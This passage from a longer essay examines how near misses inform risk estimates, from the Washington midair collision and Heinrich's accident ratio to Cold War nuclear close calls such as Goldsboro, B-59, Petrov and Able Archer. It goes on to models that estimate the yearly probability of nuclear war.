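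The layout of the routes was much more informative. A helicopter following the river's east bank at its maximum permitted height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airplane landing on runway 33. Pilots relied almost entirely on eyesight to stay apart. Under "visual separation", a helicopter crew told the controller that they could see the airplane and took responsibility for avoiding it. This had worked so often that controllers came to expect it. An Army instructor told investigators that if he knew an airplane was far away, he sometimes reported seeing it before he had found it. Homendy cites Vaughan's normalization of deviance to explain how the practice had drifted.

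On the night of the accident, the other barriers gave way one after another:

- One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, 12 aircraft in all about 90 seconds before the collision, although enough staff were present to split the job.
- The helicopter crew missed the word "circling" in the first warning about the jet and most of a later instruction to pass behind it, because of poor reception and a blocked transmission.
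- A conflict alarm sounded in the tower, but such alarms were common there, and an earlier study had estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of them are a nuisance.
- The jet's collision-avoidance system warned its pilots of traffic 20 seconds before impact, but designers had made it withhold orders to climb or descend below 900 feet, to prevent false alarms.

The helicopter was also above its permitted height, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The jet's crew saw the helicopter roughly one second before impact.

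These barriers were much weaker together than each would have looked alone. Darkness and city lights made the jet hard to pick out, and heavy traffic made it more likely both that a helicopter would be near the runway and that the controller would be too busy to notice. Frequent false alarms had made one safeguard less effective and led designers to switch off part of another.

In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. The NTSB then cites the FAA's failure to review its routes and data or act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. It also names the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to make its pilots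 aware of errors in their altimeters.

People who worked there had understood the danger without the counts. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and a group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route. The FAA did neither. It also refused to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to ground traffic. It removed the stretch of route on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the accident.

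### Heinrich's ratio and its critics

The radar counts at Washington could be written as a ratio of 4,067 encounters to 348 closer encounters to one collision. Safety managers have long used ratios like this to predict disasters from minor events, and some writers have applied them to nuclear war.

The practice goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he proposed that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies, interviewed workers about near misses, and arrived at one serious injury for every 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Many managers concluded that reducing small events would reduce deaths in proportion.

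Nobody can check Heinrich's figure. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, looked for the files behind it and reported in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that he could not find them. The more serious objection is that minor and severe events often have different causes, so reducing one may not reduce the other.

Suppose a refinery has 330 incidents a year. Of these, 320 are slips and cuts, of which one in 1,000 is fatal. The other ten are gas leaks, of which one in ten causes a death. The expected number of deaths is 0.32 + 1.0 = 1.32 a year.

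| Change | Incidents a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 330 | 1.32 |
| Halve the slips and cuts | 170 | 1.16 |
| Halve the gas leaks | 325 | 0.82 |

A manager who relies on the total would celebrate the first improvement and hardly notice the second, which saves three times as many lives. Something like this happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its falling personal injury rate as a sign that it was controlling the danger of fires and explosions.

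Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) compared American airlines and found no sign that those with more non-fatal incidents had a higher risk of passenger deaths. If anything, their risk was lower. Careful airlines may report more incidents, so this doesn't show that incidents are protective, but it is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio of incidents to fatal accidents.

Near misses and accidents can share causes even if the ratio is wrong. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) pointed out that critics often confuse the claim about causes with the claim about the ratio. They compared the causes of near misses and accidents on British railways and found them broadly similar. In Washington, too, the earlier encounters included airplanes approaching the same runway as the jet that crashed. Near misses seem to be useful warnings when they involve the same sequence of events that leads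 to the disaster, but the proportion that end badly has to be measured separately for each sequence. A ratio for slips doesn't apply to gas leaks, let alone to another industry.

### What existential risks lack

Engineers in these industries can learn from near misses mainly because they have many trials, know what most of the barriers are, and have had some disasters. Each of these helps with a different part of the estimate.

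These industries can measure r because they have many trials. Radar near one airport recorded thousands of encounters in a few years, and reactor operators have lost outside power often enough to estimate how frequently it happens. Challenges that could end civilisation are much rarer. Historians of the Cold War have at most dozens of serious crises and false alarms to study, and these involved different leaders and weapons.

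Engineers who know what the barriers are can test them without waiting for an accident. The owner of Davis-Besse ran the high-pressure pumps on dirty water to see whether they would fail. Investigators of the Washington collision found in simulations that letting the jet's avoidance system give orders down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. Some barriers in nuclear command are machines that engineers can test in the same way. But nobody can repeat a real crisis to measure how often a president or a duty officer will hold back.

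Disasters let analysts correct the whole risk calculation, including the parts that everyone forgot. The loss of *Challenger* settled a dispute between estimates that differed a thousandfold. Few reactors have melted down, so even the nuclear power industry has little of this evidence, and its estimates for the last steps of an accident depend heavily on models and expert judgment. Human extinction would leave no one to make such a correction. Smaller disasters could partly correct estimates of extinction risk, but only if they developed in the same way an extinction would.

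Researchers can borrow the NRC's way of examining a single event. They can list the barriers that stood between a false alarm and a launch, establish which failed, and ask how likely the others were to fail for the same reason. Without failure rates, this won't give a reliable probability, but it can show whether the last barrier was designed for the purpose or, like the lining at Davis-Besse, just happened to be there.

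## Nuclear close calls: what the archives show

Historians can examine a nuclear scare one barrier at a time, as the NRC's analysts do with a reactor fault, but governments still withhold many of the records. The available evidence ranges from engineers' examination of a recovered bomb to one sailor's account of a quarrel, given forty years later.

### One switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in flight over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a blog on nuclear policy, reports that each bomb probably had a yield of two to four megatons, more than a hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

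The crew had left both bombs in the "safe" position. But leaving the aircraft was one of the events that started a bomb's arming sequence, because normally a bomb left only when a crew dropped it on purpose. The aircraft's break-up had the same physical effect as a deliberate drop. History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* summarises a report by Sandia, a laboratory responsible for nuclear weapons safety. One bomb landed intact, and the crew's arming switch, still at "safe", kept it from exploding. The other hit the ground so hard that its switch moved to "arm". According to Trench Art's *Too Damn Close*, the impact also damaged the switch's contacts, so the high-voltage battery never came on.

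A safety device kept the first bomb from detonating, while the second was safe partly because of accidental damage. When the National Security Archive, a private group that gets government records released, announced Sandia's report, it stressed the second bomb, in a text that Free Government Information reposted. Two days later it updated the announcement, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014), which names the first bomb as the one that came closest to detonating.

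Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote a memo about the 1961 H-bomb accident to correct errors in a popular account. The Los Angeles Times article *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) described the memo after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a copy. Three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed or were no use in the air, leaving only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch".

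To estimate the chance of an explosion, we would need to know how often that switch failed. In a Sandia film about the accident, one engineer said that switches of this kind had moved by mistake in some 30 other incidents. We can't calculate a failure rate from that without the number of flights, but it shows that the switch was far from infallible. Another engineer in the film said that some people could say the bomb had worked as designed, and others that all but one of its switches had operated. Tinsley and colleagues studied these two readings, the resilient and the vulnerable.

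The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2013) that the danger at Goldsboro was that the bomb's own circuits would fire all its conventional explosives at the same instant, as designed. He says this made irrelevant the common reassurance that a crash can't cause a nuclear explosion because the explosives have to fire simultaneously.

The Pentagon later replaced the switch, but the Air Force kept flying nuclear-armed bombers for another seven years, until one crashed in Greenland in 1968. Arms Control Wonk (2019) describes a later accident in which an exploding missile threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead's safety features worked. The post raises the question of why so many serious accidents caused no nuclear explosion. For accidents like these, engineering is probably a large part of the answer, because crashes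 and fires have tested the safety devices many times. But the Goldsboro accident shows that at least one early design had very little safety margin.

### The quarrel aboard B-59

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its batteries were low, and its crew had been out of contact with Moscow for days. Washington had told Moscow what the practice charges meant, but Soviet officers later said the message never reached them.

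Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In the usual version, the political officer agreed, but Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused and persuaded Savitsky to surface. Savitsky was supposed to have an order from Moscow before using the torpedo, but the submarine couldn't reach Moscow, so only its officers could enforce that rule.

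Orlov's account became widely known in 2002, four decades after the event, and other submariners disputed it. Arkhipov had given a different version in a 1997 talk. He said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired bursts near it, which a startled captain could have mistaken for an attack. The historian Serhii Plokhy also places the crisis after the submarine surfaced in *Nuclear Folly* (2021). In his reconstruction, a signalman got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight and delayed Savitsky, which gave Arkhipov time to notice that the Americans were signalling an apology.

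The situation was dangerous in all these versions, but they differ on what ended it. A rule of command helped prevent the launch if Arkhipov had the authority to stop the captain, but it was luck if the jammed hatch provided the necessary delay. Even if the rule helped, Arkhipov, as the brigade's chief of staff, could travel on only one of the four submarines that the Soviet navy had sent, each with a nuclear torpedo. If B-59 had sunk an American destroyer, a wider nuclear war would still have depended on how President Kennedy responded.

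### A training tape in the warning computers

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded an exercise tape into the computers that handled real warnings, and the false attack also appeared at other command posts. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected no launches, and called off the alert.

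The barrier between tests and live operations failed, and one faulty source misled several command posts at once. An officer who took their agreement as confirmation would have counted the same error several times. The satellites and radars were a much better check because they did not depend on the tape. This is one of the clearest cases of a planned safeguard working during a Cold War false alarm.

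The evidence is also good, because officials wrote about the alarm at the time. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, warned President Carter in a message about the danger of such errors. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Many writers say that the alarm led to a 3 a.m. call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, but this is doubtful because the tape ran in mid-morning Washington time. If the call happened as he remembered it, it probably concerned another false alarm.

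NORAD then built a separate testing centre so that nobody would have to run exercises on the live system. Seven months after the first alarm, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm, a kind of failure that the new centre did not guard against.

### Petrov and the officers behind him

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, later recalled an alarm for one missile and then for four more. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and unreliable. He reported the alarm as false. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

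The satellites and the software that checked their signals had both failed. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and they would have had to pass it up to the political leaders. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues that a false alarm from one part of the warning system would not have been enough for a launch, because commanders would have looked for confirmation from other sources, such as ground radars.

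The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), adds that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's conclusion straight away. Miles argues that if Petrov's superiors had been expecting an American attack, they would have challenged it. Their quick acceptance is good evidence that they were not expecting one, but much weaker evidence about what they would have done if Petrov had told them the attack was real. Officers who checked every warning themselves and officers who believed whatever the duty officer told them would both have accepted a report that nothing was wrong.

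Petrov was also an unusual watch officer, an engineer who had helped write the instructions for the job and stood watch only occasionally. He later said that his colleagues, who had purely military training, might have passed the alarm on as genuine. If he was right, much depended on who was on duty that night, unless the checks behind him, which the alarm never tested, were as strong as Podvig thinks.

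### Two readings of Able Archer

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise came two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Many historians have written that Soviet leaders mistook the exercise for cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

Miles traces most of this story to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. Gordievsky's recollections appeared in four books, and later writers cited those books and one another. Miles consulted East German, Czechoslovak and other Soviet-bloc archives. East German officers knew the outline of the exercise in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. A Soviet general recalled that his colleagues monitored NATO's nuclear release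 channels and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, next met on 15 November and discussed only domestic matters.

Gordievsky had connected the scare to RYaN, a KGB project for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack. Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its staff were arguing about which signs to watch for, such as full car parks at government buildings or the mass slaughter of livestock. They didn't settle on a final list of 292 signs until 1986. Miles concludes that nobody in Moscow would have started a war on the project's advice.

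Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots's *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989) provides the best evidence of danger. It describes what he had seen as head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. On 5 November 1983 he read that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert for three days. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. One squadron had asked to leave off a jamming device because of a weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts took this to mean that its aircraft were carrying weapons they had never carried before, and so were loaded for war.

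Perroots told his commander that the alert was probably a reaction to the exercise and that there wasn't enough evidence to raise the alert level of American forces. A month later he read in a second report that another Soviet air force had prepared for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

A presidential advisory board that reviewed the episode in 1990 thought he had made the right choice by luck. It called his advice "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision" (quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *That Time an Airman Accidentally Prevented a Nuclear Apocalypse*) and wrote that officials had acted on "instinct, not informed guidance" (quoted in Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war*, 2021).

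Perroots stressed that Gordievsky had known nothing about the air force alert, so reports of it can't have come from his account. Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their readiness, but regards this as an ordinary response to a large NATO exercise. He also points out that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to practising the use of nuclear weapons. Commanders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. Yet according to Perroots, American photographs from about that date showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany.

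Miles and Perroots partly address different questions. Miles has strong evidence that the leaders in Moscow did not expect an attack, but it doesn't show what would have happened if American commanders had matched the alert and Soviet commanders had responded. Perroots feared such an escalation but didn't claim to know how likely it was. Miles writes that Perroots had become convinced that war was only narrowly averted, but Perroots wrote in his letter that it was uncertain whether war had been possible at all.

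The barrier Perroots provided might not work again, because it depended partly on what he didn't know. He later arranged for the most secret intercepts to reach the intelligence centre that had lacked them, so the next officer in his position would know more and might be more alarmed. Two senior CIA officials warned that without better support from Washington, another officer might recommend a precautionary alert with "serious escalatory consequences".

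The National Security Archive (2025) published their memo, among other records, after the State Department removed 15 pages on Able Archer from an official history that had been public since 2021. The Archive added other documents to argue that Soviet military fears were genuine. In one, a confidential article from February 1984, a Soviet colonel wrote that NATO's recent exercises were hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. The article shows that Soviet officers worried about such exercises, but not that they mistook Able Archer for an attack. In another document, CIA analysts admitted that they didn't know how much the "war scare" reflected real fear and how much Soviet officials were using it for their own ends.

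### A rocket to study the northern lights

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the aurora. To Russian radar operators, it looked at first like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had given notice of the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached them. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

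Some writers regard the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 as the closest a head of state has come to a launch decision. But much of the story comes from Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used the nuclear briefcase for the first time. His war in Chechnya was going badly, and he had good reason to want to appear in command. Pavel Podvig doubts that Russia came near to launching. A single rocket was an implausible start to an American attack, and relations between the two countries were fairly good. The notification system failed, but operators could correct the error by continuing to watch the rocket.

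### A launch order that may never have existed

The evidence for a story from Okinawa is much weaker. In 2015 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an account by John Bordne, a former American airman, who said that crews there received orders to launch nuclear cruise missiles during the Cuban Missile Crisis. His captain, William Bassett, became suspicious because most of the targets were not in the Soviet Union and the alert level was too low for war. According to Bordne, Bassett sent armed men to stop another officer who was determined to launch.

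If this story is true, it may be the most alarming of these cases, because an actual launch order got through. But Bassett died before the story appeared, nobody has produced a document that confirms it, and other men who served with the missiles on Okinawa said it didn't happen. Until historians find records of the order, the story should have little effect on anyone's estimate of the danger, and it shouldn't count as much as the training tape in a list of near misses.

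### Luck, control and people who refuse

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the British institute Chatham House, examined 13 incidents, from the Cuban Missile Crisis to the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001 and 2002. It concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had prevented disaster several times by disobeying instructions. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) gives the example of Gervase Cowell, a British intelligence officer in Moscow. In November 1962 he received the signal that the spy Oleg Penkovsky was supposed to give if a Soviet attack was imminent. Soviet authorities had already arrested Penkovsky, and Cowell decided not to pass the warning on.

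The political scientist Scott Sagan reached a similar view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which drew on Perrow's theory of normal accidents. He found that precautions could themselves cause danger. In October 1962 a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a faulty circuit instead sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war was starting until an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights to stop them.

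Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House study, distinguished luck from control in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017). People controlled a crisis if the procedures and devices meant to prevent a nuclear explosion worked. They were lucky if the outcome depended on something else, or on those procedures or devices failing. He argues that historians and officials often infer control from the fact that nothing exploded, although luck would have had the same result.

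Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, argues that careful leaders and effective safeguards are enough to explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, without crediting luck. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, is also sceptical of alarm, and suggests that the Cuban Missile Crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

The two sides often agree on the facts but disagree about whether a person's judgment is part of the safety system. The table shows how much each escape depended on something likely to be there next time.

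| Case | What stopped it | Would the same thing work again? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, first bomb | A switch designed for the purpose | Not reliably, which was a reason to replace it |
| B-59 | Arkhipov, by most accounts | Only with someone like him on board |
| Training tape | Checks against satellites and radars | Probably, if they work and there is time |
| Petrov's alarm | One officer's report | Unclear, because nothing tested the checks behind him |
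| Able Archer | Advice given without the full picture | Unclear, because more information could change the advice |
| Norwegian rocket | Tracking the rocket's path | Probably, for a single rocket going elsewhere |

We can count on a person's refusal to act as a safeguard only if most people in the same position would also refuse. Petrov's superiors had put a person between the satellites and the General Staff to judge the warnings, so in that sense his decision was a form of control rather than luck. Cowell's post wasn't designed to let him suppress a warning. But if most intelligence officers would have doubted a signal from a spy who might be under arrest, his refusal to pass it on wasn't pure luck either.

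We can't estimate from the famous refusals how common it is for people to hold back. Arkhipov, Petrov, Perroots and Cowell are not a fair sample, because writers chose them for having held back. The list leaves out Savitsky, who in Orlov's account was ready to fire. Even in a fair sample, four successes in four tries would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent limit, with people failing about half the time.

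Restraint also depends on the political situation, which affects everyone at once. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than at any other time. On a calm day, an officer might put the chance of an attack at one in a million before the alarm, and should put it at only about 0.1 per cent afterwards. In a severe crisis, the same officer might start at 1 per cent, and the alarm would raise that to 91 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a sensible person could dismiss a warning in 1995 and believe the same warning in October 1962.

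Tension between governments can therefore be a common cause of failure, like the staff shortage in the hospital, because it makes a false alarm harder to dismiss for the watch officer, the general and the president at the same time. The false alarms of 1979 and 1995 ended quietly, which is good evidence about false alarms in calm periods but much weaker evidence about an alarm during a war scare. In a war scare, only independent sensors, and time to consult them, would offer the same protection as in calm periods.

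### Who keeps the record

Secrecy hides some near misses completely. Lewis and colleagues warn that the absence of known incidents in China and North Korea doesn't mean there were none. *France* (Pelopidas, 2019) describes how hard it is to check claims about French nuclear command. For such reasons, the political scientist Andrew Bennett regards the known close calls as a biased and incomplete set that can help establish a lower bound on the risk. The known cases can do so only if they really were close, and if Miles is right about Able Archer, many lists include at least one that wasn't. Secrecy can also exaggerate danger, because governments conceal the safeguards that remained, so readers may learn that three devices failed but not how many others there were.

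Mistakes spread as people retell the stories. The Independent reported that both Goldsboro bombs were "armed" as they fell, although one stayed at "safe" and the other showed "arm" only because of the impact. Lawfare's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* placed the crash in Greensboro, a different city, and put the bombs' yield at 24 megatons, although Jones's memo had corrected an exaggerated yield. Simon Beard, who studies human extinction, called Able Archer a "live fire" exercise, when it was a rehearsal for headquarters staff. Each error makes the event sound worse. The National Security Archive acknowledged in *War Scare* (2013) that critics were partly justified in calling research on Able Archer an "echo chamber".

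Witnesses and officials have reasons to exaggerate the danger or play it down. Sergei Akhromeev, a senior Soviet general in 1983, accused Gordievsky of inventing the war scare to raise his standing in the West, but Akhromeev had his own reasons to deny that the General Staff had panicked. The archives that Miles used are biased too. The historian Vojtech Mastny noted that East German intelligence shredded many files in 1989 but spared those that made its agents look like competent peacemakers. Such files would tend to show calm professionals who knew that NATO was only practising.

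Researchers have commitments too. The Swiss and Austrian governments supported the Chatham House study, and Austria later campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons. Tertrais had worked for the defence ministry of France, which relies on nuclear deterrence. These ties don't refute either side's arguments, but it helps to ask what evidence each side would accept from the other. An intercepted order or a memo from the week of the crisis is stronger evidence than a self-serving recollection, regardless of which side each supports.

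It is also hard to tell how close recent incidents came to nuclear war. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, but five months later it dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days. Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then said that none was planned. President Trump claimed to have stopped a nuclear war, while India denied that American mediation had ended the fighting. Historians may have to wait decades for the documents that would show how close the two countries came to using nuclear weapons.

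## Turning close calls into a probability of nuclear war

Some researchers have tried to calculate the chance of nuclear war before archival evidence has established how close each incident came. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, searched the literature and found only a handful of such studies in seven decades. RAND, an American research institute, has noted that the United States appears to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of a nuclear war begun by mistake.

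The simplest method divides one nuclear war by 72 years to get a risk of 1 in 72 a year. Baum and colleagues reject it because in 1945 only one country had the bomb and could use it without fear of retaliation. Nearly all the other methods estimate r and p separately, and they differ mainly in what they base p on.

### A coin on its edge

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. When he wrote, the coin had landed tails 66 times in a row, but in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, it teetered on its edge before falling. Hellman argues that such close calls are evidence about how the coin is weighted, and that counting only heads and tails ignores this evidence.

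His model for using it is the Concorde, the supersonic airliner that had no fatal accident until July 2000, when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde tyres had already been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower aircraft, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Analysts could have measured how often tyres failed and punctured tanks, then estimated the chances of a fire and a crash from fires on other aircraft.

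In 2008 Hellman applied the same idea to a war that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba:

yearly risk = 0.06 × 1/3 × P(a nuclear weapon is used) × P(full-scale war follows)

Hellman found three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three did. The record contains no examples of the last two steps, so he tried a range of probabilities. With 50 per cent for each, the risk is 0.5 per cent a year. Accounts of his lowest figure for the use of a weapon differ. Baum and colleagues report 10 per cent, while Hellman himself now gives 1 per cent. With 10 per cent for the final step, the yearly risk is 0.02 per cent using the first figure and 0.002 per cent using the second.

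Hellman later put the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, with a range of a third of 1 per cent to 3 per cent. He rules out 10 per cent because the world would then have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through 66 years without such a war. He also rules out 0.1 per cent, at which the world could expect to go about 1,000 years without one. At the past rate, that period would contain about 15 crises like the Cuban one, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

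His case against 0.1 per cent depends on the value of p for a single crisis, and the people who managed the Cuban crisis disagreed about it. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said they hadn't thought there was any real risk. One such crisis in 66 years gives a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent on Kennedy's odds, assuming any war would have become nuclear, but only 0.015 per cent on Bundy's. On Bundy's odds, 15 crises would have only a 14 per cent chance of producing a war, and the rest of Hellman's risk would have to come from other dangers.

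Bundy's figure may be too low, because American officials didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. Hellman's figures for individual steps are also weak. He suggests about 25 per cent for the use of B-59's torpedo because one of the two officers involved wanted to fire it, but a sample of two is compatible with almost any probability.

### From a false alarm to a launch

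*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) covers only inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

In the American system, when one kind of sensor detects a possible attack, the system's operators hold a first conference. If a second kind of sensor also detects it, they call a threat assessment conference. If confidence is high, the president is briefed in a third conference and decides whether to launch. Public data for 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 first conferences a year. There were two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four.

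The record has essentially no failures at the later steps, so Barrett and colleagues began as Laplace did, by treating every probability as equally plausible. They assumed that the Russian system works much like the American one, that a crisis most likely comes once in 50 years, and that it lasts between 13 and 30 days. They then ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from the plausible ranges. The median result was 0.9 per cent a year. The mean was higher, at 2 per cent, because a few results were very high. The middle 90 per cent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent.

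About half of the average risk came from crises, although on these assumptions the two countries would be in crisis for little more than half a day a year. If leaders never believed an alarm in calm times, the median would fall to 0.3 per cent.

In the model, the number of false alarms is also a weak guide to the total risk. When Barrett and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms, the risk fell by a smaller proportion. Fewer alarms without a launch are weaker evidence that the later steps are safe, so the estimate of p rose as r fell. The same cancellation keeps Laplace's estimate of yearly risk close to 1/T, where T is the length of the record.

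The calculation is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check a warning, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. Keeping both countries' forces on lower alert half the time would reduce it only to 0.5 per cent. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to the exact outputs.

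### Sixty incidents without a probability

Two of the same researchers later worked with Robert de Neufville on a model of every route to nuclear war they could identify, 14 in all. Baum and colleagues divide these into two groups. In one, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first because of some other threat. In the other, it strikes because it wrongly believes that an attack has begun. The total rate is

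r(threats) × p(threats) + r(false beliefs) × p(false beliefs)

They also collected 60 historical incidents, perhaps the largest such set. But they did not calculate a probability, because they would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, and experts such as Tertrais and the Chatham House researchers disagree about that.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimated probability of nuclear war depends on that judgment. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) describes a list by Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, of 20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war. Most were American, so Phillips supposed there had been about 40 in total across both sides. He speculated that each might have had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, or even 10 per cent. The table spreads the 40 mishaps over the 66 years that Lundgren studied, treats them as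 independent and adds a lower value of p.

| Chance of war per mishap (p) | Chance of at least one war in 66 years | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.5% | 6% |
| 1% | 33% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.06% |

Every row assumes the same history, but the yearly risk varies a hundredfold between rows. The absence of war is good evidence against the top row, since it is 45 times as probable if p is 1 per cent as if p is 10 per cent. But it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only 1.4 to 1. We can therefore infer from survival that the typical mishap was not extremely dangerous, but we can hardly use it to tell an alarming risk from one ten times smaller.

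### Borrowing p from industry

In *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, Alexey Turchin used figures from other fields to estimate how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. One source he cites gives 50 to 100 near misses for every accident in several industries, while others give 300, 600 or 3,000. He chose 100, arguing that the kinds of near miss most likely to end badly would produce most of the disasters. He counted about one near miss a year for global catastrophes of every kind, including epidemics, and concluded that such a catastrophe could happen within 50 to 100 years.

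A commenter showed how much the choice of ratio matters. One near miss for each year of cold war and a ratio of 100 to 1 give an expected 0.63 nuclear winters a century, while one near miss every ten years and a ratio of 3,000 to 1 give 0.002. Turchin replied that the lower ratio was more probable and that accidents at nuclear power stations were probably the best comparison, but the guide he cited on those accidents puts the number of near misses per accident anywhere from a few to thousands. His argument has the same weakness as Heinrich's ratio for factory injuries.

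Using a fixed ratio of near misses to disasters also ignores the evidence that the world has survived so far. Turchin thinks that only about one nuclear near miss in ten is publicly known. If Phillips's 40 mishaps were a tenth of the total, and each of the 400 had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the world would have had a 2 per cent chance of surviving them all. Turchin concludes that we live in an improbable world, but it is at least as reasonable to conclude that the ratio is wrong for nuclear weapons.

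Wildeford (2022), in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, used a much shorter list of ten incidents and estimated about a 5 per cent chance that another would lead to a nuclear exchange killing at least one person. The commenter Nuño Sempere described this as starting from 10 per cent and lowering it because none of the ten incidents had led to an exchange, and thought 10 per cent was a bit high. Wildeford gave a 28 per cent chance of another incident by 2032 and about a 2 per cent chance of an accidental exchange, slightly above the 1.4 per cent that comes from multiplying 28 per cent by 5 per cent.

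### Lundgren's use of Bayes's rule

Lundgren tried to infer p from the historical record. He started with a probability of about 21 per cent that a crisis would lead directly to war, midway between Bundy's 1 per cent and the middle of Kennedy's range. He gave this starting estimate little weight, so the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis alone cut it to 11.5 per cent. He then treated all the other Cold War crises together as equal to one more Cuban crisis, and estimated a 14 per cent chance that one of the two would have led to nuclear war.

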